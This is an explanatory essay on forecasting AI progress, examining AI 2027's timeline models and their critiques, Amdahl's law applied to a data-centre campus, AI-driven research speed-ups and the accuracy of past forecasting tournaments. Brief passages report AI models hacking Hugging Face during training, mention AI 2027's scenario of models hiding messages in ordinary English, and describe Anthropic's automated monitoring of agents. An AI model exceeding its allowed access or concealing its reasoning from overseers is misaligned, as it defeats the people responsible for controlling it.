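The simpler model extends a trend in time horizons found by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2025 a leading system had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Getting there from 15 minutes takes a little over 16 doublings. At an estimated 4.5 months per doubling, that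 is about 73 months from March 2025, or April 2031.

Lifland gave this steady pace a 45% chance. He gave another 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth that slows down. In the superexponential case, *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / (1 − 0.9) months

The same 16 doublings then take about 37 months, which brings the date forward three years to April 2028. Strangely, an infinite number of doublings takes only 45 months, so a horizon of any length would arrive by December 2028. The full model also shortens the wait because AI helps with research, and lengthens it because the first capable systems may be too slow or expensive.

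The second model starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take up to about eight hours. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. Lifland's median estimates for the gaps add up to about 43 months at the 2024 pace of progress, while those from forecasters at the company FutureSearch add up to about 75 months. The FutureSearch forecasters allowed 18 months for the feedback gap, compared with Lifland's six.

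### Errors, curves and missing gaps

The forum user titotal published a detailed critique in June 2025, and the team answered it in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. The team paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. With Lifland's estimates, the corrections and other improvements moved the first model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

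About nine of those 27 months came from one bug. In the model, AI made research 1.1 times faster at the start and would make it 8.5 times faster once there was a superhuman coder. Halfway there, the code gave a multiplier of 3.06 instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended, so the model made AI useful to researchers too early. When titotal ran the model backwards, the results showed AI slowing research down in earlier years.

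The larger dispute is about the superexponential curve. According to titotal, many different curves fit METR's few data points, and they lead to very different futures. The team agrees, and concedes that the recent speed-up in the data is weak evidence and that it explained its choice of curve badly. It now argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would, by definition, have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. It adds that year-long projects depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another.

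This is a reasonable case for expecting the curve to bend eventually, but much weaker support for a bend early enough to produce a superhuman coder by 2027. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial when horizons reach weeks or months. The size of the bend is also largely a judgement, and it affects the forecast a great deal. If each doubling took 8% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the horizon in the original formula would become infinite after 56 months instead of 45.

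Another objection is that the curve reaches infinity on the same date wherever it starts. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon as soon as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. The team replies that a much weaker AI should also start with a longer doubling time, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. That fixes the absurd result, but users of the model have to change the starting horizon and the doubling time together.

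*Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, criticizes the second model on the grounds that forecasting from benchmarks and gaps has a poor record in AI, because researchers who close the known gaps tend to discover new ones. A reply to the post accepts the warning but says that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal. The model does include an allowance for unknown gaps, for which Lifland's median is 5.5 months and FutureSearch's is almost 15. Neither derived this allowance from a record of how many gaps earlier forecasters had missed, which someone taking the outside view would want.

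### Delays outside the model

Both models leave out many ordinary causes of delay, including government or self-imposed slowdowns, serious supply chain disruptions and large catastrophes. Lifland and Jurkovic adjusted for these afterwards by judgement, as did FutureSearch.

| Forecaster, April 2025 | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks-and-gaps model | After adjusting for outside factors | 80% range after adjusting |
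|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch | None | 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters added about a year because governments might intervene, AI companies might stumble, and the companies might not make superhuman coders their top priority. Adding a year to a seven-year wait multiplies it by about 1.1, while Lifland's adjustment from 2028 to 2030 multiplies the wait by about 1.6. Neither ratio comes from a set of past projects, so whether they resemble the delay ratios of real projects proves little.

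The same exclusions matter when quoting the team's newer dates. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which also puts the pace of events at 70–90% of the scenario's, gives forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. A company that pauses for safety or a government that refuses permits would make the real date later without making the conditional forecast wrong.

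### From a story to a list of claims

To turn a scenario into a probability, a forecaster first chooses an outcome. She then lists the dated claims that must come true for it to happen, notes which depend on others, and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have come true.

The table does this for the million robots a month. The 80% chances are invented and are not the authors' estimates.

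| Claim | Date in *AI 2027* | Depends on | Chance, given the earlier claims | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Trends in AI continuing | 80% | 80% |
| AI better than people at all AI research | August 2027 | The coder | 80% | 64% |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | The AI researcher, and permission to continue | 80% | 51% |
| Special zones with few regulations | 2028 | Governments trusting the superintelligence | 80% | 41% |
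| A million robots a month | End of 2028 | The zones, investment and materials | 80% | 33% |

All five steps together have only a one-in-three chance, even though each looks likely on its own. The 80% for the first step is also too high, because the team's corrected model put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at about 30%, and that is nine months after the date in the story. Changing the first row to 30% and keeping the rest lowers the chance of all five to 12%.

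Many details in *AI 2027* do not belong in the list. For example, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and the stock market rises by 30% in 2026, but the robots could arrive without either event. The chance that every sentence in the story comes true is practically zero. *AI 2027* calls the story one of many possible futures, so this low probability is not an objection to the outcomes it predicts.

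The condition "given the earlier claims" also affects the result. Suppose each of the last four steps has a 60% chance on its own but an 80% chance once the earlier steps have happened, because a world with superhuman coders is one in which AI has progressed quickly. Using the 60% figures would give 10% for the whole scenario instead of 33%.

The forecaster Nate Silver made a similar mistake in August 2015. He divided Donald Trump's route to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won. That doesn't prove 2% was wrong, but a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and should get better than even odds at the fifth.

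### Why a detailed story seems likelier

Adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more probable, because the detailed version comes true only in cases where the plain version does too. People who judge otherwise commit the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known experiments on it in 1983. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% of the students chose the second answer.

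Some of those students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. That explanation doesn't work for another experiment, in which no participant saw both versions. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professionals at a conference on forecasting. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the suspension would follow. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, and the average estimate was over three times as high even though the prediction required two events instead of one.

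A detailed scenario can make an outcome easier to believe. Readers who can't imagine why an AI company would let its systems run a country's factories may find it plausible after a chapter about an arms race with China. If they learned of a cause they had overlooked, they have good reason to raise their estimate. But they should raise their estimate that AI will run the factories for any reason at least as much as their estimate that it will do so because of an arms race, since the first includes the second.

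Breaking an outcome into parts can also make it seem more likely. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students to estimate the chances that a death in the United States was due to various causes. On average, the students gave natural causes a 58% chance, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. The outside-view forecaster can make this mistake too. If she lists late transformers, slow permits, a lawsuit and a shortage of electricians, a delay to the campus will feel more likely, even if she learned nothing new.

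One remedy is to count cases. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked instead how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% did. The colleague could imagine 100 versions of 2028, count those in which the permit office uses AI, and then count how many of those also have a campus that opens on time.

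### More than one route

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance of one route to an outcome, which may be much lower than the chance of the outcome itself. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain's systems begin to think in a form that people can't read, after a breakthrough in how they store their reasoning. *AI 2027* adds that if this doesn't happen, AI might learn to reason in an artificial language, or to hide messages in ordinary English, with much the same consequences. The same steps happening on different dates would also be a different route. If the superhuman coder arrived in June 2027 instead of March, the first row of the table would be false, but a million robots a month might still be possible by the end of 2028.

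If an outcome has three independent routes with a 33% chance each, it fails only when all three fail. Its chance is

1 − 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67 = 70%

A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of five steps and gets 33% could be badly underestimating how likely the outcome is, especially if he lists every way the scenario could fail and no way it could recover.

The routes are rarely independent, though. Suppose all three need governments to leave AI companies alone, which has a 50% chance. If each route has a 66% chance when governments do so, its overall chance is still 33%. If the routes are otherwise independent, the outcome has a 96% chance when governments leave the companies alone and no chance when they don't, for a total of 48%. If the three routes were one route described in three ways, the total would be 33%. The forecaster therefore has to look for conditions that several routes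 depend on and put them at the start of her list.

### The campus if the scenario comes true

The colleague can now state his scenario for the campus as a set of conditions. By the end of 2027, engineers are signing electrical designs that AI produced, the utility and the permit offices are using AI to process applications, and the contractors are using it to schedule crews and deliveries. The conditions cover only how people use AI, not when the campus opens.

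If the forecaster added the condition that AI removes the main causes of delay, an on-time opening would be almost certain, but only because he had assumed away most of the delay. A stricter condition makes success more likely if it holds, but it is also less likely to hold.

Suppose that, if his conditions hold, he considers ten durations equally likely: 14, 16, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 24, 30 and 40 months. These, like the other figures for the campus, are assumptions. The median is 20.5 months, close to the 20 months he started with, and the mean is 22.4. The two longest durations allow for problems that better office work can't prevent, such as a late transformer delivery.

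Eight of the ten durations are 24 months or less, so the campus has an 80% chance of being on time if the conditions hold. Like her 20%, this figure includes one case that is only just on time. The 20% came from the delay ratios of ten finished projects, but these durations are the colleague's judgements, so writing down a hundred of them would add no evidence.

His 80% is a conditional probability and her 20% is unconditional, so they don't contradict each other. To turn his number into a forecast comparable to hers, he still has to allow for the chance that his conditions fail.

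## Judging whether automation would shorten historical delays

The colleague gives the campus an 80% chance of opening on time if engineers, utilities, permit offices and contractors are using AI by the end of 2027. The ten past campuses were built without AI, but the forecaster can ask which causes of their delays AI would remove.

A forecaster starts by splitting the typical duration into stages and noting what slows each one. She then identifies which of those causes the new technology would remove, and looks for evidence that it has begun to remove them on real projects. Enthusiasts tend to skip this last step because an impressive demonstration seems to make it unnecessary.

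### Thirty-four months in two parts

The median campus in her invented record took about 34 months. We can assume that 10 of those months went to design and applications, and the other 24 to equipment, construction and grid connection, which could not start until the first part was finished. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, it takes one month and the whole project takes 25, which still misses the deadline by a month.

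A tenfold speed-up of part of the work has made the project only 1.36 times as fast. Computer scientists call the rule behind this Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that AI speeds up (10/34), and *s* is the factor by which it speeds up that share (10). Even if AI finished those 10 months of work instantly, the project would be only 1.42 times as fast, because the other 24 months would remain. With the tenfold speedup, cutting those 24 months by a third, to 16, would reduce the total to 17 months, and the typical campus would open seven months early.

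Even with a typical time of 25 months, this campus could be on time, since about half of all campuses would finish sooner. Shortening all ten past durations by the same proportion shows how many would have met a 24-month deadline.

| Design and applications | Equipment, construction and connection | Typical total | Past campuses on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 24 months | 34 months | 2 of 10 |
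| 1 month | 24 months | 25 months | 5 of 10 |
| 1 month | 16 months | 17 months | 8 of 10 |

On these assumptions, faster office work alone would justify a 50% chance of opening on time. Justifying the colleague's 80% would also require a large cut in the time spent on physical work. Even that may not be enough if equipment and the grid caused the extra delays at the slowest campuses, which seems likely. If all ten campuses spent the same 10 months on design and applications, only seven would open on time in the last row.

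AI can save less time when the stages overlap. Suppose the developer orders transformers on the first day, they take 30 months to arrive, and installing them takes four more. The total is again 34 months, but the design and applications are now done during the wait for transformers, so finishing them nine months sooner saves no time. Project planners call the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date the critical path, and AI shortens the project only if it shortens that path.

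She also needs to know who does the work in each stage. If the developer works for three of the first 10 months and officials review that work for the other seven, a developer with excellent AI saves less than three months, and the length of the review still depends on the officials.

| Stage | What makes it slow | Evidence that AI has begun to help |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers' hours, corrections | Signed designs for similar sites that took less time |
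| Applications | Officials' reviews, missing information | Shorter waits between filing and decision |
| Equipment | Full order books at factories | Shorter delivery times |
| Construction | Too few skilled workers, badly timed deliveries | Comparable buildings finished sooner |
| Connection | New lines and substations | Shorter waits between a signed agreement and power |

AI could make a stage slower. If it makes speculative grid-connection requests even easier to file, the queue could grow faster than the utility's own AI can clear it.

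### Institutions, robots and research

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy gradually, as electricity did, even if its capabilities keep improving quickly. They divide the process into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Many limits on the later stages are outside the AI, so a better model does not remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of failing to modernise it.

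They also argue that the parts of a job that AI speeds up are unlikely to be the bottleneck, because earlier software has already captured much of the gain. This is a serious problem for the colleague's argument, since engineers have had design software for decades and the typical campus in the example is still ten months late.

The forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* depends on the premise that institutions and habits will keep limiting AI's effects however capable it becomes. The paper acknowledges that its forecast is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems design and build their own successors. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies. The objection is fair because a slow start is compatible with either view.

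In their work on an "industrial explosion", Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to begin by directing human workers so that they produce more. Later, robots would replace those workers and build more robots and factories.

AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to estimate how long the economy's factories would take to produce a second set of factories if machines did all the work. Its estimate is about a year, whereas physical output now takes decades to double. Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth* gives the same figure and says it holds even under heavy regulation. Both use the same method, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The tables are also a poor guide to how long a permit takes, because they record purchases.

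The yearly doubling starts only once AI and robots can do essentially all physical work cheaply. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years on average, and that it can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gear, limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. If the million robots a month in *AI 2027* were all humanoids, production would be 24 times that limit. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise, so this is evidence against an industrial explosion by 2028 but much weaker evidence about 2040.

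*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It judged most of them unlikely to be decisive and concluded that explosive growth was plausible, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

A third view is that AI research could accelerate inside laboratories well before factories or regulators matter. A company can write code and run experiments on computers it already owns, without waiting for a robot or a building permit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* considers this path plausible but adds that recursive self-improvement alone would not immediately change industrial production. Most people would still experience change at the pace of the remaining bottlenecks. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was,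 and that some saw AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

This view assumes that neither human judgement nor a shortage of computing power will hold research back. But computing power comes from data centres, so delays in building them could slow the laboratories too.

The three views conflict less about this campus than about the 2030s. A forecaster can believe that AI research will soon accelerate, or that robots will eventually double the economy every year, and still expect the transformers to arrive late in 2029. The first stage of the industrial argument, in which AI directs human workers, is the most relevant part because a contractor could try it on a building site in 2027.

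### Seventeen times the code

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI tools spread there early and each stage of production leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two produced afterwards.

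| Output | After adopting all three kinds of AI tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

The three kinds of tool are autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. Most of the gain in code does not reach users. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still have to do to review changes and prepare releases. They also examined four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

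They measure the bottleneck with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage. At any value below one, even unlimited AI output at one stage produces only a limited overall gain.

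More capable tools might remove the bottleneck, but the study suggests that autonomy alone may not. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, and agents working alongside developers raised them by 20%. Together these account for the whole 30% increase, so agents working on their own seem to have added almost nothing to releases, even though they increased commits. A future agent that people trusted to review and release software could still change this result quickly, and no study of current tools can rule that out.

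The comparison wasn't randomised, so developers may have adopted a tool just as they started a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked for this and found that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. They couldn't measure quality well and didn't cover software that companies write for their own use. They also warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI, so their numbers may not apply elsewhere. For the campus, the study supports looking for human review between an AI's output and a finished product, but it gives no reason to expect a 30% gain in construction.

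### Faster research inside the laboratories

By May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI system, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's products and internal systems. In the second quarter of that year, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that human code review has become a new bottleneck. AI may ease that bottleneck as well. Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on past changes and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

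A newer measure covers research as well as code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates in over 90% of the work but is not fully autonomous in any of it.

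Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters with long timelines should reconsider their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Whether Anthropic has reached that level depends on what counts as substantial automation. It is well short of the level if AI has to lead the work, but far past it if collaboration counts.

Neither share is a measure of speed. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI had left it "well short of" a sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress, and that the acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, shows how this can be true even when engineers produce eight times as much code. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps them with nothing else. In his simplest model, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of

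*U* = *M*^*β*

where *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of time that used to go to coding. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is about 2.8.

Research also needs computing power, which faster coding does not supply. Kwa uses an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the overall speed-up equals the labour speed-up raised to the power 0.55. If a researcher produces 2.8 times as much, the laboratory progresses only 1.8 times as fast. To double the laboratory's pace, the researcher would have to produce about 3.5 times as much. Kwa's preferred estimate of 2.5 times for the researcher gives about 1.7 times for the laboratory. Both results are below two, though it is debatable whether they are "well short of" it.

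The eightfold increase may also include a lot of padding. In a METR trial in early 2025, open-source developers who were allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task as they did without it. A middle value of 1.8 would lower Kwa's estimate for the researcher to about two. Some of the code may also do work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they don't mean the next model arrived four years sooner.

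Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions. He also argues that an elasticity much below 0.5 is implausible at Anthropic, because at 0.3 AI would have to make coding 114 times faster to explain the extra code, and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 describes a different division of labour, so the two estimates can both be right, but neither is safe to use for a permit office.

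Staff estimates are weaker evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Developers in the METR trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warns that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

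Most of the rise from under 1% to 26% may have happened after the April statement, so the statement can't show how fast Anthropic was progressing in August. It does show that a company can automate most of its coding without doubling its pace, as with the campus that had a one-month design stage.

Physical delays also affect the laboratories' supply of computing power. According to Kwa, computing power is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 each year. If late campuses meant that computing power only doubled, the factor would be about 1.4. AI that makes researchers more productive could compensate for the slower growth, but a prediction of rapid acceleration has to account for the late campuses.

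### Having AI and using it

Measures of adoption can count anyone who has tried AI or only the work people do with it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites 40% of American adults as using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These numbers imply that AI makes people 25% more productive in the hours they use it. We can infer little from them about what happens when agents take over whole tasks, because an agent can work for many hours while its user does something else.

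The same problem affects surveys of firms and professions. A utility where one department drafts emails with AI counts as an adopter, although its engineers may study every grid request by hand. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most American doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. For the campus, the useful measures are the share of grid studies or permit reviews that officials complete with AI and the time each one takes.

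Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the common claim that ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months prove AI spreads faster than older technologies. They attribute most of that growth to curious early users and note that the total had apparently reached only 200 million a year later. They also point out that almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

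But when GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically, use of the thinking models rose dramatically. People didn't need years to change their habits, because OpenAI had removed the need to choose. A single product update can therefore remove some barriers to adoption. An update might also shorten the study a utility does for each connection, but it can't remove the legal duty to do one.

### When AI causes the delay

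AI can also add delays that are missing from the historical record. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. One of the pauses lasted two weeks, according to Axios. Ghaffary also reports that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the industry to slow AI development, which could cause further delays if companies act on it.

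A forecaster who extrapolates from the speed of AI research would miss these pauses, because the systems' new capabilities led to them. They are weak evidence about how long future pauses will last. A two-week pause delays work only slightly, but a more serious incident could lead to a much longer one, and better safeguards could make pauses rarer. A pause in training also leaves existing products available, so a contractor who already schedules crews with AI can keep doing so.

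Supervision could become another bottleneck. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before it happens, usually within seconds. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for more automated review, and people see only about 50. If people had to read all 100,000, at an assumed ten minutes each, Anthropic would need more than 400 full-time reviewers. The company avoids this by automating nearly all of the checking, but a regulator or a worried utility might not accept that.

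A delay in the AI's release matters more if the AI is needed early in the campus project. Suppose the developer and the permit offices are counting on a new system that would make design and applications ten times faster, but its release slips from January to July 2027. By then they have done six of the ten months' work at the old speed. The remaining four months' work takes less than two weeks, and the typical total for the project is about 30 months instead of 25.

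The colleague's conditions allow an even later start. They require people to be using AI by the end of 2027, but a campus on the typical schedule finishes its design and applications by the end of October. If the conditions were met only on the last day of December, AI would save no time on that work. To justify the 50% in the table, he needs the engineers and permit offices to be using AI when the developer announces the campus.

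## How accurate base-rate and scenario forecasts have been

The forecaster and her colleague could also compare how accurate their kinds of forecast have been. She can cite decades of power stations that were finished late as a reason to think his forecast is too early. To argue that hers is too late, he can cite AI systems that reached test scores years before experts expected.

Few past forecasters used only one method. Someone who predicts 2030 may have combined a base rate with a scenario and a hunch, and hardly anyone records how much weight each one got. Most of the record therefore shows how well groups of people forecast rather than how well each method works. Only forecasts from simple rules, such as extending a trend, and published scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, come close to testing a single method.

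### The tournament of 2022

The largest test that includes AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through 172 questions in four stages of forecasting and debate, and could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

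The organisers have published conflicting figures for the size of the two groups. A 2025 announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute gives 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, but a series of forum posts by the same institute gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The Economist reported in 2023 that there were 89 superforecasters, 65 experts in particular fields and 15 specialists in extinction risk, which matches the 2025 announcement.

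By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
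| Top score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Rapid improvement in large language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they are not independent evidence that the experts forecast better. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but if the outcomes amount to one surprise, the evidence favours them by closer to 3 to 1.

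Superforecasters and experts both expected climate technology to progress faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 32 times that amount, and the median expert 60 times.

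In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This may partly explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

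The typical participant failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation.

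This is the best result for the outside view in the tournament, but an algorithm that never predicts anything unusual will score well as long as nothing unusual happens. The comparison also averages over all 38 questions, so it doesn't show how well either algorithm did on AI.

### Four months of argument

The organisers also wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, but few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert finished with a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

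Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. They had argued in written threads with mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These are a few people's recollections and guesses, but they suggest that the tournament was a poor test of what a longer conversation could achieve.

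Accuracy on the resolved questions did not show who was right about long-run risk either, since the correlations between participants' scores and their views on that risk were all close to zero. One reason may be that the forecasters most and least worried about AI had given surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions, so the outcomes could do little to show which group was right about the rest of the century.

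The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Shorter forecasts of AI

Results were more mixed on an earlier set of questions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too fast, but by so little that they may not have been biased.

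Like the tournament's participants, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts has underestimated progress on a benchmark. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best system to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss was large, but it was on a single test, and most of the panel's forecasts are about events still years away.

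Forecasters who already expected rapid progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the 2025 results with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people in late 2024 and early 2025. Most respondents had worked in or studied AI, and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030.

| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
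|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

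The forecasters were close on two of the five tests, underestimated progress on two and overestimated it on one. They had an easier task than the tournament's participants, because they were forecasting one year ahead instead of three and had seen two more years of progress. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. So, as in the tournament, accuracy in predicting the next year's test scores is little help in deciding whose long-run date to believe.

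Their forecast of public concern was more than three times too high, which fits the usual complaint that AI enthusiasts exaggerate. But they underestimated revenue from customers, a measure of deployment, by nearly half, even though they were unusually optimistic about AI.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed a year and a half of forecasts and reached a similar conclusion. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only company leaders had mostly overestimated it, in his view slightly. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to score, so his review is a well-informed case for one side. His rule for company leaders is that what they promise in six months happens in six to 18. That is a delay ratio between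 1 and 3, which can be a substantial error for someone who has to plan around the date.

### *AI 2027* against the calendar

Scenarios are hard to grade because a dated prediction is false if the event happens a month late, even when the scenario is nearly right. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, therefore measured pace. A pace of 1 means that events are happening as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value in October, so the pace for this prediction was about a third.

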